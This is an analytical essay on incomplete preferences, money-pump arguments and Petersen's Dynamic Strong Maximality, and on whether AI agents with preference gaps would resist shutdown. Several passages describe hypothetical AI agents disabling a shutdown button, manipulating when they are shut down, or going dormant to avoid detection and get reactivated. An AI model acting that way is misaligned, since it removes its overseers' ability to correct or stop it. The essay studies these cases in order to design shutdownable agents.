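The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz challenges Rational Decomposition. Suppose the customer's gaps come from being undecided between ranking the flavours by richness, which puts pistachio first, and by freshness, which puts it last. The first swap improves richness and the second improves freshness, so there is a reason for each, but together they are a loss on both rankings. So it seems that the series is irrational though neither swap is. Gustafsson replies that the example as stated needs a customer who doesn't look ahead. More fundamentally,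 he thinks a ban on the series has no practical use if it never requires the customer to choose differently at any point.

An obvious answer is that the second swap is irrational, because a customer who has already given up mint with chips could have a reason to refuse plain mint. In that case, Rational Decomposition holds but Separability fails.

Separability also matters when the customer knows what they will do. Suppose they have a firm habit of taking the flavour with nuts whenever neither option is better. They are certain to keep the pistachio, so the first swap seems harmless. Gustafsson replies that none of the premises refers to what the customer believes about the future. The argument would fail if breaking the habit were irrational, but Separability rules that out. His logic is right, but the result is odd, because the rule requires the customer to guard against a mistake they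 know they won't make.

### Paying to keep what you have

The cautious customer is safe from the two-swap pump. Gustafsson next considers a pump in which one branch leads to a choice between A− and B, and the other to a choice between A and B−, a souring of B. Caution doesn't help here, because each branch contains an option worse than one on the other branch. But this pump is also non-forcing, so an exploiter might gain nothing from it.

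The forcing version needs one more premise, which Gustafsson calls Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity. If a gap between two options remains when one of them is made slightly worse, it must also remain under some slight worsening of the other. Suppose the customer has no preference between pistachio and mint with chips, even if the price of either changes by 10 or 20 cents. They are holding mint with chips, and they know that the shop will make up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series.

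| Offer | If the customer accepts | If the customer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mint with chips, 10 cents poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Mint with chips, 20 cents poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Pistachio | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Pistachio, 10 cents poorer | Mint with chips |

The customer reasons backwards:

1. At offer 4 they have no preference, so they might do either.
2. At offer 3 they can have pistachio for free. Refusing might lead to paying 10 cents for pistachio, and can't lead to anything they prefer to free pistachio. Caution requires them to accept.
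3. So at offer 2 the choice is between mint with chips at a cost of 20 cents and free pistachio. They have no preference, so they might do either.
4. At offer 1, refusing might lead to paying 20 cents for mint with chips, and can't lead to anything they prefer to paying 10. Caution requires them to accept.

The customer pays 10 cents for a cone that they could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

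A well-known weakness of backward induction is that it seems to assume people would go on trusting their own rationality even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids this assumption by supposing that the customer could reach offer 4 without having done anything irrational, and showing that this leads to a contradiction. He then does the same for offers 3 and 2. So a rational customer accepts at offer 1, and the argument doesn't depend on what they would expect of themselves after a mistake.

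The last step is from exploitability to irrationality. Gustafsson argues that the customer's preferences are irrational because a rational person's preferences wouldn't leave them open to this kind of exploitation in any possible situation, whether or not a shop like this exists. He doesn't blame the customer for paying at offer 1, which may be sensible given those preferences.

Ten cents is a small sum, but if the gaps are robust enough, Gustafsson can repeat the scheme until the customer pays a large one. He wouldn't need to repeat it with Thornley's agents, because their gaps between runs of different lengths have no maximum size. Suppose an agent will get a long run in which it earns $100 if it refuses four offers. Offer 1 is a long run that earns $2, offer 2 is a long run that earns $1, offer 3 is a short run that earns $50, and offer 4 is a short run that earns $49. The same reasoning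 leads a cautious agent to accept the $2. An agent that behaved like this would be useless as well as exploitable, so the proposal needs a way to avoid at least one of the premises.

### Whether the past should count

Separability is the premise critics reject most often. Gustafsson defends it by comparing the lost option to a sunk cost. Mint with chips is no longer available by the time of the second offer, so on his view it is a mistake to let it affect your choice between the remaining options.

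Gustafsson also considers a customer who assumes that their own earlier choices were rational. The customer reasons that giving up mint with chips was rational only if they were going to stop at pistachio, so they should stop there. Gustafsson sees why you might reason this way about other people, whose past moves help you predict their next ones. But the second offer is the customer's last choice, so they have no later choice to predict.

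Another way out is to say that getting plain mint after giving up mint with chips is a different outcome from just getting plain mint, and a worse one. Gustafsson replies that outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it isn't rational to care about this one. He has a point about the danger of redescribing outcomes, because if there were no limit on how finely we could divide them, we could excuse any series of choices.

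But the comparison with sunk costs seems weak. Someone who sits through a terrible film because they paid for the ticket makes their evening worse by considering the past. The customer who refuses plain mint because they remember the mint with chips gives up nothing they prefer to what they already have, and avoids a foreseeable loss.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, argues that Gustafsson seems to treat agents as if they had no memory. That isn't quite right, because under Separability the customer can remember everything, but those memories can't make any of the remaining options irrational. The objection is still a good one for designers of artificial agents, because they can build an agent that records what it has turned down and uses that record.

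### Refusing anything worse than what you turned down

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a policy that avoids the money pump without filling any of the agent's preference gaps. An agent that has turned down some option X doesn't later choose anything it likes less than X. In the two-swap pump, a customer who has given up mint with chips will refuse plain mint, but can still end up with either mint with chips or pistachio.

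Thornley argues that the policy will never force an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y, because Y is worse than X. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so both remaining options would be worse than X. An agent that looked ahead would have seen this and taken X.

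According to the essay, the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for Completeness. In the four-offer pump, a customer who has refused to pay 10 cents for mint with chips can't later pay 20, and one who has refused free pistachio can't later pay for it. So anyone who gets past offer 1 ends up with one of the two flavours for free.

Read literally, the policy allows the customer to pay the 10 cents at offer 1, because they haven't turned anything down yet. To refuse, they need a reason based on their later choices, and Gustafsson's principle of caution can supply one. If the customer knows that they will follow the policy, then refusing offer 1 leads to free pistachio or free mint with chips. They prefer free mint with chips to paying for it, and they don't like free pistachio any less than paying for mint with chips, so by the principle of caution they should refuse. Dynamic Strong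 Maximality, the rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids the difficulty with offer 1 by having the agent choose among whole plans.

### Possible or rational

Gustafsson would object that both the policy and resolute choice violate Separability, because they make a customer's choice depend on what the customer gave up earlier. A customer with no history who is offered pistachio or plain mint might take either, but one who has just given up mint with chips always takes the pistachio.

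Thornley accepts this, but answers that it matters very little whether an artificial agent is irrational in that sense. The important question is whether resolute choice is possible, and people make plans and stick to them all the time. If developers can train agents to do the same, money pumps give those agents no reason to fill in the gaps in their preferences.

This seems to me the right answer to the question that an engineer has to ask, although the conditional in it is important.

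A designer needs more than the possibility of agents that stick to their plans. The agents must do so reliably over long series of choices and in situations unlike those in training, and only experiments can show whether training produces such agents.

*There are no coherence theorems* rightly separates the claim that rationality requires complete preferences from the prediction that very capable agents will have them. Someone might reply that the prediction follows from the claim, because very capable agents will be rational. But any pressure on a capable agent to complete its preferences presumably comes from the losses it would otherwise suffer. In these pumps, the agent that takes account of the past loses nothing, while the one that obeys Separability and caution pays for its own ice cream. Pressure to perform well would therefore give an agent no reason to obey Separability and caution.

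The money pumps therefore constrain an agent's policy. An agent that wants to avoid foreseeable losses can't be willing to choose either option at every preferential gap while ignoring the options it has already turned down. It can meet this constraint by completing its preferences or by keeping track of its past choices. Completeness is required only if we also assume Separability, and an engineer can build an agent that violates that assumption.

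### Preferences defined by behaviour

Gustafsson's chapter is about mental rankings, whereas Thornley's proposal is about behaviour. Thornley's reply to both the chapter and Gustafsson's later paper, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, is that agents can choose resolutely.

A behavioural definition makes the money pump a more concrete threat, because a gap is then a disposition to choose at random. If the agent will in fact make the second swap some of the time, we don't need to settle whether that swap is permitted.

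It also makes the reply harder to state. At the second offer, a resolute customer can choose pistachio or plain mint, and always chooses pistachio. On Thornley's definition that looks like a preference for pistachio, which would mean that there is no longer a gap. To keep the gap, the definition has to be restricted to choices with no relevant history. This restriction is reasonable, but it means that an agent can have a gap under the definition and still choose quite predictably in the middle of a plan.

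### Objections to the policy

Several readers of Thornley's essay objected that an agent following the policy effectively has complete preferences. Once it has given up A for B, it will never accept A−, just like an agent that ranks B at least as high as A. If decision theory is about outward behaviour, it shouldn't matter that the agent describes itself as having a gap between A and B.

It takes more than one run to tell a gap from indifference. Suppose a customer starts with plain mint and is offered pistachio. If they accept, they are then offered mint with chips in exchange for the pistachio. Someone who was indifferent between pistachio and plain mint would always accept the second swap. A customer with a gap will sometimes refuse, and the policy lets them do either, since mint with chips is better than the plain mint they gave up. One refusal could mean that they prefer pistachio to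 both kinds of mint. But if on other days they keep plain mint when offered pistachio, no single utility function fits their choices.

A critic can grant this and make the objection more carefully, by describing the agent as picking a utility function at random before the series begins and then maximising it. In the two-swap pump, a customer who picks richness ends up with pistachio and one who picks freshness keeps the mint with chips, so neither ends up with plain mint. This description fits the ice cream case well. It would amount to a weaker kind of coherence theorem, according to which an agent that avoids losses acts within each series as if its preferences were complete.

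Another objection is that someone with no preference between two things has no grounds for refusing a swap, so an exploiter can move them in whichever direction is profitable. If that were right, avoiding exploitation would require complete preferences. But the objection applies only to an agent that accepts every swap it doesn't dislike. The customer who has given up mint with chips has a good reason to refuse plain mint, because accepting would leave them with something worse than they started with.

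One reader asked for an actual example of a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't behave stupidly. The policy alone doesn't provide one, since it shows only that gaps in an agent's preferences needn't lead to losses in known series of trades. The agent must also do useful work, and its gaps must keep affecting its behavior if they are to help with shutdown. The picture of the random utility function is worrying because it threatens this last requirement. A customer can harmlessly settle on richness for one visit to the ice cream shop, but an agent that settled at the start of a long deployment on a ranking that put longer runs above shorter ones would have a reason to resist shutdown until the deployment ended.

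## A planning rule that avoids losses and keeps the gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences can escape the two-swap pump by considering the options it has already turned down. Thornley's policy does this one option at a time. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), a rule for choosing between whole plans. He proves that an agent following DSM never takes a loss it could have foreseen, and argues that the agent doesn't end up acting as if it had filled in its gaps. The journal *Theory and Decision* has since accepted a paper by Petersen on dynamic choice without completeness.

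### Consistency without transitivity

Petersen's rule builds on Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley thinks that transitivity asks too much of an agent with gaps, because it can force a comparison that the agent has no basis for making. Suppose a teacher can only estimate three students' marks:

| | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
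| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equal, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. (The argument relies only on this pattern, though it might seem more natural to leave Bob and Carol unranked and call Ann and Carol equal.) Transitivity would require the teacher to put Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may do that but doesn't have to.

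Bradley requires only Suzumura consistency, a condition due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Write X ≿ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent is Suzumura consistent if, for any series of options,

X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≿ Xₙ implies that it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

In other words, no circle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference. The teacher meets this condition because nothing puts Carol above Ann, but the professor in Gustafsson's example doesn't, because the professor's preferences among the three ranks run in a circle. For an agent with complete preferences, the condition is equivalent to transitivity. Suzumura also proved that an agent meets it exactly when someone could fill in all the gaps in its preferences, without reversing any it already has, and get a complete and transitive ranking. So any agent that meets Petersen's requirement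 has preferences that could become complete.

The usual rule for choosing with gaps is Maximality, which allows any option that isn't worse than another on the menu. If the teacher has one prize to give, Maximality allows Ann or Carol. Bradley objects that Bob is out, because Ann is better, and that Carol ranks equal with Bob, so Carol should be out too. Bradley's own rule, Strong Maximality, removes every option that is worse than another, then every option that ranks equal with one already removed, and so on until nothing more goes. In symbols, the agent may choose α from a menu A if and only if

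there are no β and γ in A such that β ≻ γ and a chain of indifferences within A links γ to α,

where α counts as linked to itself. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, this rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent. The ice cream customer's preferences are transitive, and for transitive preferences Strong Maximality and Maximality give the same answer.

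### How DSM removes the losing plan

DSM applies Strong Maximality to plans, where a plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might reach. Let M(n) be the set of strongly maximal plans among those still available at point n, and let n₀ be the start. DSM permits plan p at n if and only if

(a) p is in M(n), and
(b) there is no q in M(n) such that q is in M(n₀) and p is not.

The second condition applies when several plans are acceptable now. The agent drops any that were unacceptable at the start, provided that at least one of the others was acceptable then.

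In the two-swap pump, A is again mint with chips, B is pistachio and A− is plain mint.

| Point | Plans still available | Strongly maximal | Permitted by DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | Keep A; swap once for B; swap twice for A− | A, B | A, B |
| Offer 2 | Stop at B; swap again for A− | B, A− | B |

At offer 2, plain mint passes condition (a), because the customer has no preference between it and pistachio. It fails condition (b), because mint with chips ruled it out at the start, and nothing ruled out pistachio. Petersen informally describes this condition as excluding plans that were earlier worse than another acceptable plan. That is slightly misleading here, since the customer never preferred pistachio to plain mint, and plain mint is excluded because of mint with chips, which is no longer available.

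DSM therefore violates Separability, Gustafsson's premise that only the options still available should count. But it never requires the customer to choose something they like less than another available option. It also gives the right answer at the first offer in Gustafsson's four-offer pump. Paying the 10 cents is worse than refusing every offer, so no permitted plan includes it.

### What the rule guarantees

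Petersen's first result is that a Suzumura consistent agent that applies Strong Maximality to each choice separately is immune to forcing pumps when there is no uncertainty. The agent doesn't need DSM or foresight. To force a trade, an exploiter has to offer something the agent strictly prefers to what it has. If a series of forced trades ended in a loss, the agent would strictly prefer each option to the one before it, but also strictly prefer the first option to the last. Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. Gustafsson's four-offer pump doesn't refute this result, because it works on agents that look ahead and take precautions, whereas a short-sighted agent would decline to pay for something it already had.

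Short-sighted agents can still lose in non-forcing pumps, and DSM is meant to prevent this. Petersen proves that, under certainty, an agent that follows DSM and reconsiders its plans at every step can reach exactly the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start. Suppose the agent has followed DSM up to some point n.

1. Take a plan that was acceptable at the start and leads through n. Fewer rivals remain at n, and removing rivals can't make a plan unacceptable, so it passes (a). It also passes (b), which excludes only plans that were unacceptable at the start.
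2. Now take a plan that leads through n but was unacceptable at the start. The agent reached n by following some plan that was acceptable at the start, and by step 1 that plan is still acceptable. So (b) excludes the other one.

The agent's later choices therefore never conflict with its earlier judgement, and it never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have had.

Under uncertainty, a plan has to specify what the agent will do in each event. Suppose a coin flip determines what the shop has left. The customer can have pistachio or mint with chips if the coin lands heads, and pistachio or plain mint if it lands tails.

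| After heads | After tails | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Pistachio | Pistachio | Permits |
| Mint with chips | Plain mint | Permits |
| Mint with chips | Pistachio | Permits |
| Pistachio | Plain mint | Rules out |

The last two plans both give the customer pistachio half the time. The other half, the first of these plans gives them mint with chips and the last gives them plain mint, so the last plan is worse by Independence. Yet the customer has a gap between the options in each choice taken separately. They may eat plain mint after tails, but only if they would have taken mint with chips after heads.

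Petersen extends the result to uncertain cases like this one under three assumptions. The agent values a plan by averaging over the events it covers, its preferences stay the same as it moves through the tree, and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The last assumption holds for a coin flip but fails when a supervisor reads the agent's plans before deciding whether to press the shutdown button, because the chance of a press then depends on what the agent would do after one.

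To cover such cases, Petersen switches to backward induction, which needs an extra rule for later choices that the agent's preferences leave open. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed splitting the problem into versions, one for each option the agent might take at such a choice, and comparing the solutions. Petersen proves that this isn't enough if the agent uses Strong Maximality alone.

Strong Maximality can go wrong when combined with backward induction. Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Carol now or wait and choose between Ann and Bob. The teacher would later choose Ann over Bob, so the first choice is between Carol and Ann. They are unranked, so Carol may get the prize. Strong Maximality rejected Carol when all three were on the menu because she ranked equal with Bob, but backward induction removes Bob before the teacher considers her. DSM avoids this mistake because condition (b) refers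 to the whole set of plans at the start, where only Ann was acceptable. Petersen uses DSM with backward induction to get his result under uncertainty, even when probabilities depend on the agent's later plans.

These results answer the objection that agents with gaps must choose dominated strategies. They hold for trees of any size, so they also address Wentworth's suggestion that the usual examples work only by leaving out most of the trades available in a larger world. They assume an agent that can compare all its plans and remembers which were acceptable at the start. No real agent could list every plan for a long deployment, so a trained system could at best approximate the rule.

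### Permitted, required and chosen

DSM protects the agent by restricting what it does after it has turned something down. Over a long series of choices, these restrictions might add up until the agent behaved as if its preferences were complete. Petersen coined the word "trammelling" for this. Trammelling would undermine the case for gaps, because an agent that acted as if it had complete preferences might also resist shutdown.

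Petersen and Eric Chen start their part of the argument from a distinction in Bradley's paper between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent makes. If someone takes a banana when they could have had an apple, we learn that their preferences permitted the banana, but not that those preferences ruled out the apple.

Petersen and Chen give the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that has no preference between a bale of hay and a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, and it acts just like a mule that prefers hay. But it could equally have set off towards the water, and it may do so tomorrow. Similarly, the customer who has swapped mint with chips for pistachio will certainly refuse plain mint, but plain mint was never a permitted outcome, so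 they have lost nothing that was open to them at the start. If the agent reaches the end of a tree and finds more choices, Petersen and Chen treat these as a continuation of the same tree, which a good plan would already have covered.

A single run can't show that an agent's preferences are complete, because telling a gap in its preferences from indifference requires seeing what it chooses from several menus.

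But some complete ranking would put each plan that DSM permits at the top. Within a single tree, an agent following DSM therefore behaves much like one that draws a utility function at random and then maximises it. Petersen and Chen show that the agent hasn't made this draw before it starts to plan.

### Options the agent didn't foresee

The argument from permitted plans doesn't work if the agent later finds an option it had never considered, since no plan could have provided for it. Petersen offers formal results for these cases. He imagines an agent that believes some outcome is final, reaches it, and then discovers it has another choice to make.

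Trammelling does not occur if the new choice contains no new outcomes. Suppose a customer swaps mint with chips for pistachio and then learns that the shop will let them swap back. Both flavours were acceptable at the start and still are, so the customer may choose either.

DSM is harder to apply when outcomes appear that the customer didn't plan for. Suppose the customer again swaps mint with chips for pistachio, believing this to be the last trade, and the shop then offers plain mint for the pistachio. A customer who treated this as a new problem might accept and end up worse off than they began. Petersen therefore extends DSM by attaching the new tree to the old one and asking which plans would have been acceptable in the combined tree. The customer could have kept mint with chips, which they prefer to plain mint, so ending up with plain mint is unacceptable and they keep the pistachio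 every time. Petersen concedes that this is a form of trammelling, because the customer now reliably chooses pistachio over plain mint despite having no preference between them and never having planned for that choice.

Some regrets have nothing to do with gaps. A customer who takes plain mint because they don't know that the other counter has mint with chips will wish they had gone there. So would a customer with complete preferences who was indifferent between the flavours they knew about. But an agent that is only Suzumura consistent can also have regrets that come from its own preferences. Suppose that A ≻ C and C ≻ B, but the agent has no preference between A and B. It may choose B over A and then discover C. It can now keep B, which is worse than C, or switch to C, which is worse than the A it passed up. Petersen rules this out by assuming transitivity from here on.

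Petersen then sets a limit on trammelling by dividing the possible outcomes into classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two in different classes. No discovery can make the best outcome in a class unacceptable, because nothing the agent could discover is better. So however the tree grows, the agent can still choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

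This fits Thornley's proposal that agents should satisfy POST, which means that they have preferences only between runs of the same length. If such an agent can rank all the runs of each length, then the runs of each length form a class, and the agent will never be required to choose the best short run over the best long one, or the reverse.

However, the guarantee protects only the best outcome in each class, and an agent that always wants to earn more may have no best outcome. Even if there is one, the agent will usually be choosing between runs that are much worse. Suppose an agent turns down a run that ends on Friday with $50 earned and picks one that ends on Sunday with $40. It then unexpectedly gets the chance to stop on Friday with $30. That is worse than the Friday run it turned down, so extended DSM requires it to carry on until Sunday. The agent will therefore choose the longer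 run every time, even though it has no preference between the two runs still available.

The division into classes also fails for gaps of limited size. The ice cream customer can't compare pistachio with plain mint but ranks both above mint with raisins, so comparable outcomes no longer fall into separate groups. Thornley's unlimited gaps avoid this problem, at least for runs that are certain. But Petersen's formal limits assume that the newly discovered tree has no chance events, and he left trees with chance for later work. An agent that doesn't know when people will shut it down faces chance events in nearly every choice.

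### Wentworth's objection

A couple of months after *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* appeared, John Wentworth objected in the comments that Petersen had defined trammelling in a way that missed the problem. As Wentworth understands DSM, the agent picks one of the permitted plans when it is switched on, and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. On his view, DSM moves all the trammelling to that first moment, and the result is still like a complete agent even though nobody knows beforehand which plan it will pick.

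For shutdown, what the agent does matters more than what else its preferences permitted. Suppose people will press the button at noon unless the agent spends $10 on disabling it. If it leaves the button alone, it will have earned $50 by noon. If it disables the button, it will have earned $90 by midnight, after subtracting the $10. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between these runs, and neither is worse than any other available run, so DSM permits both. If it chooses at random, it will sometimes disable the button and defend that plan against anyone who tries to change it.

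Petersen agreed that permission isn't enough. He had never meant DSM alone to make an agent allow shutdown. Thornley's proposal adds conditions on how the agent chooses between lotteries, which require it not to give anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. An agent that strictly preferred one length of run would have a reason to do so, so these conditions depend on the agent having gaps between runs of different lengths. Petersen's results about permitted plans are evidence that following DSM doesn't close those gaps. He added that he hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it satisfied both DSM and Thornley's other conditions.

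In a follow-up post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth attributed much of the confusion to the word "preferences". It can mean the preferences that designers feed into a rule such as DSM, or those that an observer would infer from what the agent will spend resources on. Designers can write gaps into the first kind, but shutdown depends on the second. Wentworth had become fairly optimistic that some rule would produce lasting gaps in behaviour, but was still unsure whether Petersen's did.

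Thornley replied to *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* by granting that an agent that sticks to its plans acts, in a money pump, as if it had completed its preferences. He denied that this would lead it to resist shutdown, and gave an example with two actions:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 90% chance, earning 1 | 10% chance, earning 1 and then 2 |
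| Block the button | 10% chance, earning 0 | 90% chance, earning 0 and then 2 |

An agent that maximised its expected total would block the button, because 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But leaving the button alone gives a higher total for each length of run, 1 rather than 0 for one length and 3 rather than 2 for the other. Thornley would train the agent to prefer any action that is better in this way. The agent would then strictly prefer to leave the button alone, and trammelling couldn't change that, because it turns gaps into preferences but doesn't reverse existing ones. Thornley called this new thinking and wasn't yet confident in it.

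The argument therefore depends on whether interfering is worse at every length. In Thornley's example, blocking the button uses some resources but otherwise changes only the chance of each length. Wentworth's post describes a way around this, and the coin example has the same structure. Pistachio corresponds to being shut down, mint with chips to a long run that goes well, and plain mint to a long run that goes badly. Suppose that, without interference, people would press the button after heads but not after tails. The agent will then end up with the one plan that DSM rules out. If interfering uses no resources, DSM requires the agent to choose a different plan, and one option is to prevent the press after heads and cause one after tails. The overall chance of a press is still one half, but the agent gets a good long run instead of a bad one by controlling when it is shut down. If interfering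 uses a small amount of resources, DSM may no longer require it, because the agent does slightly worse when it is shut down. But its long runs still go much better, so interfering isn't worse at every length, and Thornley's condition doesn't forbid it.

Wentworth has the stronger argument about shutdown. Petersen's results are still useful because they show that an agent can stop losing without closing its preference gaps, which removes one reason to expect the gaps to close. But other conditions must determine what the agent does about the shutdown button, and those conditions must hold when the agent can choose which of its runs get cut short.

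### Crossing a gap to get something better

Another reader of Petersen's post raised a difficulty that doesn't involve chance. Suppose the customer starts with plain mint and knows that the shop will offer to swap it for pistachio, and then to swap the pistachio for mint with chips. Keeping the plain mint is worse than making both swaps, so DSM only permits the customer to end up with pistachio or mint with chips. Both outcomes require the first swap, so the customer will always trade plain mint for pistachio, even though they have no preference between the two.

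Petersen answered that DSM still leaves both final outcomes open. That is true, but the reader was worried about the step in between. The hope was that an agent with gaps would improve its position on its own side of a gap and never act to cross to the other side. A DSM agent crosses whenever it has something better to come back to. The reader's example was an agent that arranges to be reactivated under better conditions, then goes dormant for a while to avoid detection. This example applies if people can switch a system off and on again, or if a copy can carry on its work, but not if a run ends for good at shutdown, as it does in Thornley's definition of a trajectory.

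The other kind of agent with gaps keeps what it has, so it wouldn't cross. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies a decision maker of this kind, who goes through a list while holding one option and gives it up only for one they prefer. Mu works out which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and which preferences could lie behind a given pattern. Answering Wentworth's question about behaviour requires this sort of inference.

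If their preferences are transitive, this decision maker never ends up with something worse than another item on the list. If an item were better than their final choice, it would also have been better than whatever they were holding when they reached it, so they would have taken it. They don't need DSM for this, and they only need to remember what they are holding. The order of the list still matters, because what they hold at the start affects what they end up with.

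In a list, the customer can compare the plain mint they are holding directly to mint with chips. In the reader's example, they can get mint with chips only by first trading for pistachio, and a customer who keeps what they have will refuse that trade. They don't cross the gap, but they pass up a certain improvement they could foresee, which Petersen's standard for avoiding losses doesn't allow. An agent in that position has a reason to change how it chooses.

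## The argument that agents will complete their own preferences

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them in. An agent that keeps what it has whenever its preferences don't rank the options will pass up improvements it could have foreseen. If it commits in advance to more complete preferences, it can do better even by its original ones. If this is right, a capable agent would remove the gaps, and designers couldn't rely on them to stop it from resisting shutdown.

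This reverses a position that Wentworth defended in the 2019 post *Why Subagents?*. Wentworth and Lorell credit the reversal to Nate Soares, the first author of *Corrigibility*. They wrote it up after Thornley entered a contest with the idea of using incomplete preferences for shutdown, which made the question seem more urgent.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In Wentworth's earlier picture, an agent with gaps in its preferences behaves like a committee that gives up what it has only if every member agrees. The ice cream customer can be treated as a committee of two, with one member who cares about richness and one who cares about freshness. Both are happy to swap mint for mint with chips. But the freshness member vetoes swapping mint for pistachio, and the richness member vetoes swapping pistachio for mint, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

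A committee like this exists for any finite set of options, provided that the agent's preferences are transitive. It has one member for each complete ranking of the options that respects the agent's existing preferences. The members all agree wherever the agent has a preference. Wherever it has a gap, the members disagree about which of the two options is better, so at least one of them will veto a swap in either direction.

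The committee usually needs far fewer members than there are complete rankings that fit the agent's preferences. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen considers an agent with preferences over three runs. The shutdown button stays unpressed in two of them, and the agent prefers the one in which it earns more coins. It can't compare either with the third run, in which someone presses the button. Five rankings fit these preferences, counting those with ties. Wentworth replies that two are enough, one with the pressed run at the top and one with it at the bottom.

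Each member's scores are a utility function, so the committee is a version of the set of utility functions in Dubra and colleagues' theorem. When the outcomes are certain, only the order of each member's scores matters, but for lotteries the sizes matter too. The committee is a way to describe the agent's preferences, and a machine can have such preferences without containing anything like a committee.

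### Gains that a veto gives up

A veto protects the committee from money pumps because no swap, and therefore no series of swaps, can leave any member worse off. Wentworth had argued on these grounds that a financial market, whose traders each refuse bad deals, can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

Soares accepts that such a system can't be money-pumped, but thinks that a capable one would also avoid passing up certain gains. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which Soares based on a real conversation with Wentworth, gives an example in which Alice and Bob are offered two trades. The first costs Alice a pepper and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and costs Bob two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would break even. Alice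 could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off.

Alice and Bob can both expect to gain from an agreement even if they can't pay each other. Suppose they know they will get one of two offers, with equal probability: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Without an agreement, whoever would lose $1 would veto the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

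Soares concedes that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. That seems true of bodily organs and probably of most markets. But Soares's prediction is about far more capable AI systems, which would have more to gain from such agreements and be better at finding them.

### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell's example is about choosing a pizza together. They score the toppings as follows:

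| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. From time to time, someone offers to replace their pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. So John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

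They could agree to waive these two vetoes. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get a single offer, which is equally likely to be anchovy or pepperoni. There are four equally likely cases:

| Start | Offer | With vetoes | With both waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
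| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

With vetoes, they get mushroom a quarter of the time, pepperoni a quarter of the time and anchovy half the time. David's average score is 2.25 and John's is 1.75. If they waive both vetoes, they get pepperoni half the time and anchovy half the time, and their averages rise to 2.5 and 2. Both do better because the chance of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces mushroom, which they both like less.

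Once they have signed, the pair rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. There are no gaps left.

### Why the contract is random

Waiving both vetoes doesn't always help both members. Suppose the single offer is pepperoni three times in four. The pair will then have many more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than to swap mushroom for anchovy. If they waive both vetoes, the chance of ending up with anchovy falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and David's average falls from 2.375 to 2.25, so he wouldn't sign.

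Wentworth and Lorell solve this by choosing at random, when the contract is signed, which vetoes to waive. John always waives, and David waives with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy is then 1/2 again, the chance of pepperoni rises from 3/8 to 1/2, and each member gains 0.125.

Because the contract keeps the chance of anchovy constant, anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom will like the change, whatever they think of anchovy. So the contract would also satisfy a larger committee, or one whose members cared far more about anchovy than David does. This matters for Thornley's agents, whose preferential gaps are unlimited in size.

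The general argument concerns any three options where the agent prefers one to another and has no preference between either of them and the third. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern strong incompleteness. The ice cream customer showed it with pistachio and the two kinds of mint. In the pizza case, let p be the probability of adding a preference for anchovy over mushroom, and q the probability of adding one for pepperoni over anchovy.

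1. Raising p makes anchovy more common, and raising q makes it less common.
2. Set both to 1 and see how common anchovy is. If it is more common than it was originally, lower p. If it is less common, lower q.
3. At some point in between, anchovy is exactly as common as before. The overall effect is then to replace some mushroom with pepperoni.

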